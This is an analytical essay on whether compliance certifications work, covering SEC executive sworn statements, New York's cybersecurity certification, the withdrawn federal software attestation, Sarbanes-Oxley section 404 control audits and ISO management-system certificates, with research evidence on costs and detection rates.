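The best-known evidence comes from an SEC order of 27 June 2002, which required the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent financial reports or explain under oath why they could not. The deadline for 688 of the companies was 14 August. If investors had doubted these companies' accounts, share prices should have risen when executives swore and fallen when they failed to.

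Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that certification was a "non-event" for the companies that certified, as was the day after the deadline for those that had not, probably because investors already knew which companies were in trouble. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, summarised the same research and noted that more than 95 percent of the companies certified on time. Those that did not were all in bankruptcy proceedings or had well-publicised accounting problems.

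Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, did find an effect among banks. She studied 40 bank holding companies, all of which certified on time, and calculated their abnormal returns, the part of a share's price movement that the overall market does not explain. If a bank's shares would normally have risen 0.5 percent in a day but rose 1.4 percent, the abnormal return was 0.9 percentage points, or 90 basis points. Hirtle estimated that certification was worth 85 to 100 basis points to the banks. Outsiders find it hard to judge what a bank's loans are worth or how quickly its risks are changing, so they might learn more from a bank's sworn statement than from a supermarket's. In line with this, the size of the gain was related to features that make a bank harder to assess, such as information-intensive lending.

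The gain on the day of certification was statistically significant only for banks that certified at least five days early. Hirtle suggested that the first few certifications settled much of the market's doubt about all the banks. That is plausible, but the banks all certified within about two weeks, so other good news for banks in that period could have contributed. She also found that analysts' forecasts of the banks' earnings varied less in the following year, which she treated as preliminary evidence of a lasting effect. In *Taking the Oath*, Griffin and Lont studied the wider group of companies and, according to Hirtle, found more volatile share prices around the certification dates but no significant abnormal returns.

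Bruce Haslem, who studied certification with Bhattacharya and Groznik, said of it, "It imposes cost, but there's not a lot of benefit," according to Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*. Their share-price data don't fully support that conclusion, because share prices show whether investors learned anything from the certificates and are only indirect evidence of whether an officer asked harder questions before she signed. Harvey Pitt, the SEC's chairman, had wanted executives to take personal responsibility and think seriously about the quality of their disclosure. He declared that the order had had "the desired effect" in a statement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *SEC Staff Completes Processing of CEO CFO Statements*. His evidence was weaker still, because signed forms don't show how much thought went into them.

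A better test would compare the errors that later came to light in the accounts of companies with and without personal certification. This is difficult because the SEC had extended certification to all listed companies under Sarbanes-Oxley by the end of August 2002, leaving researchers without an obvious comparison group. Laboratory evidence is mixed. In an experiment described by CPA Practice Advisor (2016), self-certification promoted honesty, but 14 of the 15 managers who had certified and carried on with a failing project did so again at the next stage.

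Prosecutions do not settle the question either. The most famous defendant was Richard Scrushy, founder and chief executive of HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation hospitals that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. He was the first chief executive tried for false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley. Five of HealthSouth's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud and testified against him. He argued that his subordinates had hidden it from him, and in June 2005 a jury in Alabama acquitted him on every count. Four years later, a judge in a shareholders' civil suit, where the standard of proof is lower, held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

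The acquittal shows how hard it can be to prove what a chief executive knew, even with five senior witnesses. It is weaker evidence about section 906 itself, because the jury also acquitted him of the other charges. Few prosecutions for false certification have followed, but the small number is hard to interpret, because a prosecutor who can prove that an officer knew the accounts were false may be able to charge the fraud itself and would then have little need of the certificate. Sarbanes-Oxley also created a securities fraud offence with a maximum of 25 years in prison, five more than the highest penalty in section 906.

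### New York's cybersecurity certification

Hacking methods change faster than accounting rules, but New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms in the state, still requires an annual cybersecurity certification (23 NYCRR 500.17(b)).

At first, a firm had to certify that it complied with the regulation. A firm that had protected nine systems out of ten therefore had no suitable form to sign. Since an amendment in 2023, a firm must either certify that it "materially complied" during the previous year or acknowledge that it did not. A firm that acknowledges non-compliance has to list the requirements it missed, describe how far it fell short, and either give a timetable for fixing the problems or confirm that it has fixed them. Its highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer both sign.

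The regulation also requires the firm to have enough data and documentation to demonstrate material compliance, and to keep its records for five years. Section 906 gives a chief executive a reason to keep a file for her own defence, whereas New York requires the file and can ask to see it, which makes it harder to sign without evidence. Because firms can admit non-compliance, the regulator should also learn of some problems before a breach reveals them, although a firm that does so hands over a list of its own violations. Its lawyers will therefore scrutinise whether each gap is "material", a term they can interpret broadly or narrowly.

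The department has penalised firms for false or improper certifications. In April 2021, National Securities Corporation, a broker that also sold insurance, agreed to pay $3 million. The department found that it had falsely certified compliance for 2019 when it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. In June 2022, the cruise company Carnival, which came under the regulation because it was licensed to sell insurance in New York, agreed to pay $5 million. The department's findings included missing multi-factor authentication and improper certifications covering three years.

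Both cases followed break-ins, so the regulator had not learned of the gaps from the certificates. The companies paid, but the sums covered several violations, so we can't tell how much the false certifications cost them. The missing protection was about as easy to check as a relief valve, whereas the adequacy of staff training is harder to check. These cases give executives good reason to verify the concrete requirements before they sign, but less reason to worry about the vague ones.

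### The federal software attestation

The US government asked companies that sell it software to attest that they followed certain secure development practices, which came from a framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The choice of practices stemmed from a presidential order of May 2021. According to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), the standard attestation process took effect in 2024 and lasted less than two years.

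On 23 January 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, withdrew the two memoranda behind the requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) effectively criticised the policy as box-ticking, writing that it had "imposed unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Vought added that the policy had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored the threat from insecure hardware. Each agency must now decide what assurance it needs from a supplier, based on its own risk assessment. It may still use the attestation form, and it may write contracts that let it request a list of a product's software components.

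The withdrawal was partly expected. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the administration had already retracted a directive to add collection of the form to federal procurement rules, and many in the industry had taken that as a sign of disapproval.

Steve Lipner, executive director of the software industry group SAFECode, disagreed with the official reasons. He wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode had not found the attestation especially burdensome. He said any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the framework's requirements already and would produce the evidence in its ordinary work. The company only had to state that it followed the practices, without writing a separate document to prove it. SAFECode's main complaint had been that the form covered too few of the framework's practices.

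Lipner also argued that a single form gave sellers a consistent target and spared agencies the work of inventing their own requirements. If ten agencies now write their own questionnaires, a company that sells to all of them will have to analyse and answer each one, which takes time it could have spent making its software more secure. The change was meant to cut paperwork but could therefore increase it. Morrison Foerster's lawyers also expected the change to create more uncertainty for sellers.

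Neither side offered evidence about the security of the software. Vought's memorandum gives no figures for the burden and cites no study showing that attestation drew money away from better protection. Lipner wrote that agencies could know that vendors who attested were following best practices, but an agency knew only that the vendor had said so. His point about cost also partly weakens his case, because if a careful company can sign without changing anything, the form makes software safer only by getting careless companies to improve or by keeping them out of the market. Testing whether it did would require comparing weaker suppliers' practices before and after they signed, or counting the serious flaws in their products. The requirement was in force so briefly that even a careful study might not have found an effect.

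## Documented controls under Sarbanes-Oxley section 404

Section 404 has been in force since November 2004, long enough for researchers to check what companies certified about their controls when they issued accounts that later proved wrong. Researchers can also compare companies that need an outside auditor's opinion on their controls with companies that Congress or the SEC has exempted from that requirement, though management must assess the controls in both groups. The cost of complying is hard to establish.

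### What the work costs

The cost of complying with section 404 is hard to isolate because the auditor charges one fee for examining the accounts and the controls, and the software that stores evidence of approvals may also run the payroll. To estimate the cost, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, studied 98 companies that had outgrown their exemption from the auditor's attestation. According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year the exemption ended. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, when some companies paid their auditors for a trial run, and they generally levelled off in the year after the exemption ended.

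Audit fees rise as companies grow, but after GAO adjusted for revenue, companies subject to attestation still paid 19 percent more than exempt ones. GAO warned against generalising from so small a sample. A 2017 study cited in the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) put the increase at 8.8 percent, or about $100,000 a year.

GAO calculated from a 2013 survey that the auditor's fee made up almost half of what companies subject to attestation spent on section 404. Most of the rest goes on the company's own staff, consultants and software. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, companies with a single location spent about $700,000 internally, and those with ten or more spent about $1.6 million.

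Individual companies report much larger sums. Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* reports that the chief executive of Arcutis, which develops skin treatments, told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that his company had spent $11 million so far on the auditor's attestation. A member of another company's audit committee told GAO that the company's auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while the audit fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB, the audit regulator, for demanding more. PCAOB officials replied that neither the standard nor their approach to inspections had changed since 2007. Auditors may still have become more cautious about what an inspector might ask to see.

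Small companies carry a heavier burden relative to their size because much of the work is the same whether a company sells $50 million of goods or $5 billion. But one popular illustration of this is misleading. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* quoted an earlier GAO finding that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, against 13 cents at companies worth over $1 billion. Most companies that small did not yet have to comply with section 404, so most of the gap must come from the expense of auditing any small company.

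Other costs are indirect. The law professor Lawrence Cunningham told the same House subcommittee that companies may pay out dividends or buy back shares to stay below the size at which attestation begins. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham, 2025) also cites research linking the requirement to less spending on research and fewer patents. Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) testified that indirect costs of this kind may have little to do with a company's size, which would make size a poor basis for deciding which companies to exempt.

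None of these estimates separates useful work from defensive paperwork. An auditor who spends ten hours on the sales manager's margin reports charges the same fee whether seven of those hours go on tracing odd invoices and three on writing up the file, or the other way round.

### The 2007 revision

The first auditing standard was so expensive to follow that the PCAOB replaced it after three years. Auditing Standard No. 5, adopted in 2007, required auditors to start from the accounts as a whole and focus on where a material misstatement was most likely. They no longer had to evaluate how management had reached its own assessment. They could gather less evidence on lower-risk controls and rely more on tests by the company's own staff. An auditor who had once worked through the routine controls over a low-risk fixed-assets account could now do much less there and spend the time on revenue.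 At the same time, the SEC issued guidance that gave management similar freedom.

The PCAOB also reworded the definition of a material weakness, replacing "more than a remote likelihood" of a material misstatement with a "reasonable possibility" of one. The two thresholds are logically almost the same, although the new one sounds higher. Both phrases come from the accounting rule on uncertain losses, which classes events as probable, reasonably possible or remote, so anything more than remote is at least reasonably possible. The PCAOB changed the wording because companies and auditors had been applying "more than remote" to smaller chances than the board intended. A finance director who had treated a 2 percent chance as "more than remote" might not call it a "reasonable possibility".

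Accounting Today's *SEC's Cox 404 Costs Will Go Down but No More Delays* reported that SEC chairman Christopher Cox told Congress the new standard and guidance would lower costs for small companies. GAO found in 2013 that attestation costs had fallen since 2004 for companies of all sizes. One study GAO reviewed found that audit fees rose by more than 50 percent when companies first became subject to attestation between 2004 and 2007, compared with a median increase of 13 percent in GAO's own sample from 2019 to 2023.

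Not all the savings came from the revision. Companies only had to draw their flowcharts once, and auditors got faster with practice. Cunningham put the early savings from such causes at 16 to 31 percent. The samples also differ, and by 2019 auditors were examining controls more closely even in exempt companies, so ending the exemption added less work.

Reports of material weaknesses became rarer in the same period. That could mean that controls had improved, that auditors had stopped reporting trivial flaws, or that they were missing serious ones. Distinguishing these explanations required finding companies whose controls were known to be bad.

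### How often the reports gave warning

In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) identified incorrect section 404 reports by starting with companies that had restated their accounts, that is, withdrawn and corrected published figures. They kept those whose misstatements they could link to a control weakness that existed at the time, then checked the section 404 reports that had accompanied the faulty accounts. Since every company in the sample had a weakness, every report that described its controls as effective was wrong.

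The result can be written as an early-disclosure share:

early-disclosure share = R ÷ W

Rice and Weber studied companies that restated their accounts and had a material weakness in their controls while the accounts were wrong. They found that 32.4 percent of these companies reported a material weakness at the time, while the rest certified that their controls were effective. The share reporting a weakness had declined over time, so the falling number of reported weaknesses was poor evidence that controls had improved.

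Rice and Weber later worked with Biyu Wu on a larger group of 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to the American Accounting Association, 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand, and another 314 admitted to one when they restated. The remaining 211 may have had sound controls and made an honest mistake, or they may have had bad controls and never said so. The share of companies with weak controls that reported them before restating is therefore about 30 percent (134 of 448) if only companies that admitted a weakness are counted, and about 20 percent if all 659 are.

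The early-disclosure share of about a third covers only companies that restated their accounts, so it can differ from the share of all weaknesses that are reported under section 404. Suppose 200 companies have a serious weakness. Half of them report it and fix it before it does any harm, so they never restate. The other 100 publish wrong accounts and later restate them, and 32 of these had reported a weakness beforehand. The early-disclosure share is 32 percent, but 132 of the 200 companies, or 66 percent, reported their weakness before any restatement. A study that starts from restatements leaves out the companies that reported and fixed a weakness in time, which lowers the share. It also leaves out unreported weaknesses that never led to a restatement, which raises it. Rice and Weber acknowledged that their results might not apply to companies that do not restate.

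They also found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed to raise outside capital, were larger, used one of the biggest audit firms, or paid their auditors more for non-audit services. Companies were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health, had a record of control problems, had auditors who put in more effort, or had recently changed their managers or auditor. A new finance director can blame a predecessor for a weakness, but one who reports a weakness after signing several clean reports has to explain those reports. Weaknesses are hard to find, but that difficulty alone would not obviously make reporting vary with a company's need for capital.

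Later studies found similar figures. A 2023 study in GAO's review found that auditors had given 34 percent of companies with unreliable accounts an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of the misstatement or the year before. The rest had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public. Cunningham cited a lower range from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms. From 2013 to 2022, between 8 and 26 percent of the control reports that preceded a serious restatement mentioned at least one of the accounting issues behind it. This test is stricter than Rice and Weber's, because a reported weakness in payroll controls would not count as a warning about misstated revenue.

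In another study that GAO reviewed, auditors had reported material weaknesses before only 36 of 127 frauds, or 28 percent. But companies with a reported weakness were more likely than others to have a fraud come to light within three years. For investors, a reported weakness is therefore much stronger evidence of risk than a clean report is of safety.

### What happened to companies that spoke up

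Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) found that after a restatement, class-action lawsuits and departures of managers and auditors were all more likely at companies that had previously reported control weaknesses than at companies that had certified effective controls. The evidence on SEC sanctions pointed the same way but was weaker. A law meant to encourage early warnings should leave companies better off for giving them, and these findings are closer to the opposite.

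Rice, Weber and Wu's explanation was that a manager who has reported a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that she knew nothing about it. A chief executive with an alarming memo in her folder has the same problem. They concluded that enforcement was unlikely to give companies a strong incentive to comply, which may be why most restatements come from companies that had claimed effective controls.

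Another possible explanation is that the companies that reported weaknesses had worse ones, and a company with terrible controls is more likely to be sued and to lose its finance chief whatever it discloses. The researchers could compare companies with similar restatements, but they could not choose which of two otherwise identical companies disclosed its weaknesses.

The finding covers only companies that went on to restate, so it doesn't show that a signer should keep quiet. Disclosing a weakness may help prevent a restatement by forcing the company to deal with it. Suppose a restatement would cost a finance director $1 million in lost pay and legal trouble if she had certified effective controls, and $1.5 million if she had reported a weakness. With a 10 percent chance of a restatement, silence has an expected cost of $100,000. If she reports the weakness and nobody fixes it, the expected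 cost rises to $150,000. If reporting it gets it fixed and the chance drops to 4 percent, the expected cost falls to $60,000. These numbers are invented, and they leave out an annoyed board and a possible immediate drop in the share price. But they suggest that disclosure makes sense mainly when the signer expects her company to fix the weakness, and that she otherwise has good reason to stay silent.

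### What an outside auditor adds

Company insiders surveyed in 2008 and 2009 thought that the benefits of the auditor's attestation outweighed its costs, especially once they had some experience of it. They knew the work firsthand, but people who have spent two years building a system may be inclined to think well of it. SEC staff concluded in 2011 that auditors' testing had generally led companies to disclose deficiencies that management had not previously disclosed, and that it appeared to improve financial reporting.

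The size threshold allows a more careful comparison. From 2004, companies had to comply if outside investors held at least $75 million of their shares, while smaller companies could wait. A company with $76 million in outside hands is otherwise much like one with $74 million, so a consistent difference between companies just above and just below the threshold may well come from section 404. Iliev (2010), whose work Cunningham cited, found that companies just above it had lower accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that comes from accounting entries, such as a sale recorded before the customer pays. Managers who want to make their results look better often do so through accruals, so lower accruals are usually a good sign, although they can also mean that the accounting has become too cautious.

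Iliev's comparison has two limits. The smaller companies had put off both management's assessment and the auditor's attestation, so the comparison cannot show which one mattered. Companies could also hold down the value of the shares held by outsiders to stay below the threshold, and those that did may have had something to hide.

Simple comparisons between exempt companies and the rest are less informative. Cunningham reported that in 2014, 42.4 percent of exempt companies said their controls were ineffective, against 23.9 percent of all companies. He did not think such figures supported the idea that control audits improve reporting. The gap could support that idea if companies neglect their controls when no auditor has to attest to them. It could also exist because exempt companies are small and have too few staff to divide up the work, which an audit would not change.

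The SEC restatement figures in GAO's report are inconclusive. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5 percent of the smallest exempt companies had a material restatement each year, compared with 2.7 percent of medium-sized companies subject to attestation, 4 percent of emerging growth companies (a separately exempt group of mostly young firms), and 1.5 percent of the largest companies. A low rate could also mean that companies missed errors, since they can correct only the ones they find.

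The best evidence against auditor attestation comes from companies that were exempted from it. The SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) exempted many companies with annual revenue under $100 million, and the attestation rate among these companies fell sharply. Yet a recent study described in the SEC's 2026 proposal found no significant difference between newly exempt companies and those still subject to attestation, either in the material weaknesses that managers disclosed or in the quality of financial reporting.

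This does not necessarily contradict the earlier research. The newly exempt companies had already built their controls and had them audited, so any decline could take years to show. Their auditors must also still understand the controls and tell the audit committee in writing about any material weakness they find. The SEC cautioned that audits have changed so much since the 2000s that old studies may overstate both the costs and the benefits of attestation today. Control audits may also do a lot of good at first but little after many years.

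Exempt companies may buy an auditor's attestation voluntarily, but the SEC estimates that fewer than 6 percent did in 2024. Most seem to think it isn't worth the price. That doesn't prove that attestation is worthless, because the company pays the whole bill and, as Langevoort pointed out about controls in general, other investors may share the benefit.

Scrutiny of financial controls may also have benefits outside the accounts. In *Operational Externalities of Intense Scrutiny over Financial Reporting Controls*, Down, Schroeder and Shepardson (2022) studied companies that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects, such as drug makers. They found that FDA inspectors became less likely to find deficiencies once intense scrutiny of financial controls began, even though spending on those controls could have drawn money away from the factories. Perhaps employees who learn to follow up anomalies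 in the accounts become more likely to follow them up in production too.

### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB inspects audit firms by reviewing the files of selected audits. These inspections provide a test of whether a low early-disclosure share is inevitable. If auditors miss weaknesses because nobody could have found them, inspectors' criticism should make no difference to that share.

DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, compared changes over time at audit firms that received more critical inspection reports with changes at firms that received less critical ones. Suppose the share of control audits that inspectors find fault with rises from 10 to 30 percent at one firm and stays at 10 percent at another. If only the first firm then issues more adverse opinions, neither a general trend nor that firm's usual strictness can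 easily explain the increase.

DeFond and Lennox found that auditors issued more adverse opinions after inspectors reported more deficiencies. They tested whether the auditors were only protecting themselves by failing clients whose controls were sound, and concluded that the extra adverse opinions went to clients that deserved them. Audit fees also rose, which fits their view that the auditors were testing more rigorously.

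According to Compliance Week's *PwC Shows Uptick in Audit Deficiencies in Latest Report*, inspectors examined 55 audits by PwC, one of the four largest audit firms, for their 2017 report and found problems in 13, or 24 percent. Inspectors tend to choose riskier audits, so 24 percent is not an estimate for the firm as a whole. After the inspection, PwC revised some of its opinions on clients' controls from favourable to adverse, although the controls themselves had not changed.

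Company representatives also blame inspection for the growth in paperwork. Auditors, finance executives and audit committee members told GAO that PCAOB inspectors raised more low-level issues and required more documentation. Both accounts could be true, because an inspector who arrives a year later can judge the audit only from its file. Fear of inspection therefore gives an auditor reason both to test more thoroughly and to write everything down. DeFond and Lennox show that inspection improved detection, but not how much of the extra fee paid for that improvement.

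### Cunningham's case against the control audit

Cunningham's testimony is the fullest recent argument that section 404 has turned into box-ticking. He argued that companies had come to design controls to be auditable rather than effective, and that the law treats good controls almost as an end in themselves. A company's accounts can be accurate despite weak controls, or wrong despite strong ones. He also passed on reports from practitioners that audit teams sometimes spent less time on difficult accounting judgements because they had to document and test controls exhaustively. Langevoort had expected much the same two decades earlier.

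The early-warning figures support Cunningham. If most companies with a serious weakness certify that they have none, much of the documentation is not serving one of its main purposes. But the figures are consistent with two remedies. Cunningham wanted to exempt more companies with low revenue and give more weight to officers' certifications and boards. DeFond and Lennox's results suggest that inspecting auditors more closely would also raise the detection rate, though at a higher cost.

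His argument from restatements is weaker. He noted that companies disclosed 479 of them in 2024, up 10 percent on the year before, and took their persistence as a sign that section 404 had not materially reduced errors. By his own figures, though, restatements had fallen 73 percent from their peak of 1,788 in 2006. The number of companies that file US annual reports on domestic forms fell by only about 15 percent between 2004 and 2024, according to the SEC. Section 404 may deserve little credit for the fall in restatements, because the accounting rules and other things also changed, but such a large drop does not support his conclusion. The peak could reflect companies finding old errors as they examined their controls for the first time.

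Cunningham conceded that the law may have been most successful in curbing earnings management, in which managers choose accounting treatments to produce the results they want. He added that the later evidence was mixed. His concession is substantial because documents alone are unlikely to deter a manager who wants to flatter the accounts. Something else in the process, perhaps the auditor's questions or the manager's fear of them, seems to have changed how some companies behaved.

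His claim about the diversion of auditors' time most needs testing. He offered no measurements of it, and Down and colleagues found the opposite effect in factories, though an FDA inspection is very different from an argument over how to value a pension fund.

### The SEC's 2026 proposal

When Cunningham testified, the House subcommittee had two draft bills before it. One would have required the SEC to revise the size thresholds (House Financial Services Committee, *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, 2025). In May 2026 the SEC made its own proposal, which would require an auditor's attestation only from companies that have spent five years under the reporting rules and whose outside shareholders have held at least $2 billion of shares for two years running. Comments closed on 20 July, and the SEC does not appear to have adopted a final rule by early October.

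The SEC estimates that 1,596 companies would become exempt, about 60 percent of those that now need an attestation. If each saved $219,000, the median increase that GAO found, the total would be about $350 million a year. The saving could be larger because these companies are bigger than the ones GAO studied. It could also be smaller, because they have already paid the start-up costs and some would keep the attestation anyway.

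The SEC accepts that controls and accounts may become less reliable at some of these companies. It argues that this risk is acceptable because the remaining large companies make up 93.5 percent of the value of publicly held shares, and because analysts and big investors watch many of the newly exempt ones. It also hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies to go public. But Rice and Weber found that larger companies were less likely to report the weaknesses they had, so it may be a mistake to assume that established companies need less checking.

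Management at every exempt company would still have to assess the controls and report whether they are effective. The finance director would therefore keep her flowcharts and folder, but no auditor would have to give an opinion on whether her assessment was right.

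## Certified management systems under ISO standards

An ISO certificate is stricter in one respect than the section 404 report of an exempt American company, because an outside certification body has to examine the management system. Certification is also usually voluntary. Companies apply because a customer insists, because they want to impress buyers who cannot see inside the factory, or because their managers expect the work to improve the business. Many therefore have good reason to care more about the certificate than about the system behind it.

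### What the certificate covers

A paint manufacturer certified to ISO 9001, the quality management standard, must find out what its customers require, control how it makes the paint, deal with faulty batches and try to improve. The standard doesn't specify how many years the paint has to last. If the company promises five years and its customers are content with that, it can hold the same certificate as a rival whose paint lasts fifteen.

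ISO 14001 follows a cycle called Plan-Do-Check-Act, in which a company sets environmental goals, gives people the means to pursue them, measures the results and corrects what went wrong. Because the company chooses the goals, a factory that releases 50 tonnes of solvent a year and aims for 48 can qualify, while one that releases 10 tonnes but has never hired an auditor has no certificate. The company must also work out which environmental laws apply to it and check that it obeys them. The certification body does not replace the regulator, though, and a certified factory can still break the law.

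Under ISO 27001, a company assesses the risks to its information, decides what to do about them, and compares its decisions with a list of reference controls (93 in the 2022 edition). It has to justify leaving out any control, and its managers have to accept the remaining risk. Two companies with identical customer databases could accept very different risks and both be certified.

An ISO assessor mainly judges whether a company has an orderly way of pursuing aims that it largely set itself, whereas an auditor under section 404 must judge whether a serious error could get past the company's controls.

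Every certificate also has a scope, so the paint company might certify the plant that supplies a car maker and leave out two older ones. *How to Hack Compliance*, by Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, describes how some organisations under American security rules similarly rearranged their networks and teams so that auditors would have fewer systems to examine. A customer who sees the certificate's logo on a delivery van would need to read the certificate to learn which plants it covers.

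### From the gap analysis to the next certificate

Danylak, Lins and colleagues (2022), in *Making Sense of Certification Internalization*, traced how organisations adopt security and data-protection certificates. They reviewed 60 articles and conducted 16 interviews with people at five IT and cloud providers and eight certification bodies or related organisations. Few of the interviews concerned ISO 27001, but the other certificates they covered involve much the same steps.

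The work starts with a gap analysis. A small team inside the company, often with a consultant, compares the standard's requirements with what the company already does. The requirements are abstract, so the team may ask the certification body what one of them means. Certification bodies are not allowed to give advice tailored to the company, but they usually offer general hints, such as pointing to industry practice. Many interviewees thought this comparison was one of the most valuable parts of the process. At one provider, it led to more automated and proactive checks of whether employees' access rights still made sense.

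The comparison can also lead to very little change. Another requirement was to keep a record of how the organisation processed personal data. One provider had no dedicated tool for this, but its team decided that "it [is] enough to know where to find the information" and built nothing. That may have been sensible, or it may have left a gap that would matter in an emergency. To find out which, an outsider would have to ask for the information and see how long it took to arrive.

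The team then writes the documentation. Much of what people do at work has never been written down, so the team has to ask them. Danylak and colleagues found that some teams told employees in detail how to meet the requirements, some described existing practice and changed as little as possible, and others worked out the answer with the people who did the job. A team that writes the procedures on its own can match them neatly to the standard, but its procedure for cleaning a vat may list the steps in an order that none of the paint mixers follow.

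Before the certification audit, the company must audit itself and have its senior managers review the system. The certification body then usually audits the company in two stages. The assessor first reviews the documents and checks whether the company is ready, then visits to see whether people follow the documents. The assessor can only look at samples. Danylak and colleagues found that assessors relied mainly on the required documentation and supplemented it with interviews and technical tests.

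An assessor who finds that the company has not met a requirement records a major or minor "nonconformity", and the company must deal with a major one before it gets the certificate. Some teams contested findings by explaining why a requirement could not apply to their systems, and some persuaded the auditor to interpret it differently. A few teams deliberately pointed auditors to problems because they wanted an outside finding that would force their colleagues to act. Such a finding may also help a security manager whose requests for money have failed. One provider said that outside pressure created "a completely different urgency and importance".

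A certificate normally lasts three years. The assessor returns at least once a year for a shorter surveillance visit and does a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. Between visits, staff fix the problems the assessor found and update the documents when the company changes its products or procedures. If the first audit takes four days and the two surveillance visits take two days each, the assessor is on site for eight of about 1,095 days. For the other days, the assessor relies on records, which are accurate only if staff filled them in honestly at the time.

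Repeated audits make it harder to ignore a problem forever. One auditor told Danylak and colleagues about audits in which a recommendation had nearly become a major nonconformity over two years because the company had not acted on it.

### Cramming for the audit

Olivier Boiral, a Canadian management scholar, has interviewed people in certified organisations about what the standards mean in their daily work. In *ISO 9000: Outside the Iron Cage* (2003), he described some as quality enthusiasts, some as dissidents, and others as "ceremonial integrators", who went along with the system without believing in it much. Danylak and colleagues cite this study in defining symbolic certification, in which an organisation barely passes the audit and never makes the standard part of its ordinary work.

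Boiral later compared ISO certificates with academic degrees. A student who mainly wants the diploma can cram, pass the exam and soon forget the subject. He found organisations that treated the certificate the same way, rushing to update their procedures and records shortly before the auditors arrived.

Suppose a supervisor at the paint factory is meant to inspect the solvent drums for leaks every Monday and sign a sheet. The sheets stop in March, and the assessor is due in November. If the supervisor rewrites an outdated inspection procedure in October, he is doing honest work late, but if he fills in 30 missing sheets in one afternoon, he is inventing evidence. The assessor may then see a complete set of sheets, and to detect the fabrication would have to notice that the ink and handwriting never vary, or check the drums.

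A week of cramming before an audit can still do some good, since somebody who checks the drums only because an auditor is coming may find a leak. The comparison with degrees slightly understates what a certificate is worth, because a degree never expires, whereas the assessor comes back every year. But it also overstates the certificate's worth, because organizations choose and pay their own assessors, which students do not usually do with their examiners.

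Boiral's interviews can explain how companies cram for audits but not how common cramming is. People who resent the paperwork may be more willing to talk about cramming, while managers proud of their certificate may hide it. To measure it, a researcher could date every record in a sample of certified companies and count how many were created in the month before an audit. Surprise visits halfway between audits would be better still, though the companies that agreed to them would probably be the ones that cram least.

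Cramming also occurs under other standards. Stevens and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, write that many organisations do compliance work only before an audit and then neglect security until the next one. They mention the American retailer Target, which was certified as meeting the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013 and suffered a massive data breach that November. We cannot tell from one breach whether Target had prepared only for the audit, whether the standard was too weak, or whether the attackers would have got into almost any retailer. For that, we would need the breach rates of similar companies with and without certificates.

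Using a standard daily would not solve every problem, because the requirements themselves may be flawed. Stevens and colleagues examined the payment card standard and two others, which protect American taxpayers' information and the electricity grid. Six researchers, with an average of 14.3 years' experience in digital security, assumed that an organisation followed every word and recorded each requirement that could still leave it insecure. Four compliance experts then assessed the findings. Some requirements directly created a vulnerability. Others lacked necessary instructions, could not be enforced as written, or were so ambiguous that one reading led to the wrong action.

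This is another example of means-ends decoupling. These particular flaws may not apply to ISO 27001, which gives companies more freedom to choose their controls. But a company can also use that freedom to choose poor controls and then follow them faithfully.

### Which certified companies use the standard

Customers seem to make a large difference to how well certified firms comply. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose their level of compliance strategically, based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from them.

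Suppose a paint company gives two customers copies of the same ISO certificate. One is a car maker whose engineers visit the mixing room twice a year and would cancel the contract if they found untested batches. The other is a chain of hardware shops whose purchasing department files the certificate and never calls. The company has a strong reason to test the car maker's paint every day, and a much weaker reason to test the paint for the shops.

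Customers ask for certificates partly to avoid checking suppliers themselves, but if Christmann and Taylor are right, the customers who check anyway can trust the certificate most. Another possible explanation for their finding is that demanding customers choose suppliers who were already careful. In that case, a hardware chain that began inspecting its suppliers might discover more problems without changing any supplier's habits, though dropping the worst suppliers would still help the chain.

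Aravind and Christmann (2011) studied whether daily use of ISO 14001 affects environmental performance. They compared certified and uncertified facilities, and separated the certified ones by how well they had implemented the standard. Across the whole sample, certified and uncertified facilities did not differ significantly. Only the high-quality implementers did better than uncertified facilities. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes the low-quality implementers as firms that had not put much time or money into maintaining and updating their environmental management systems.

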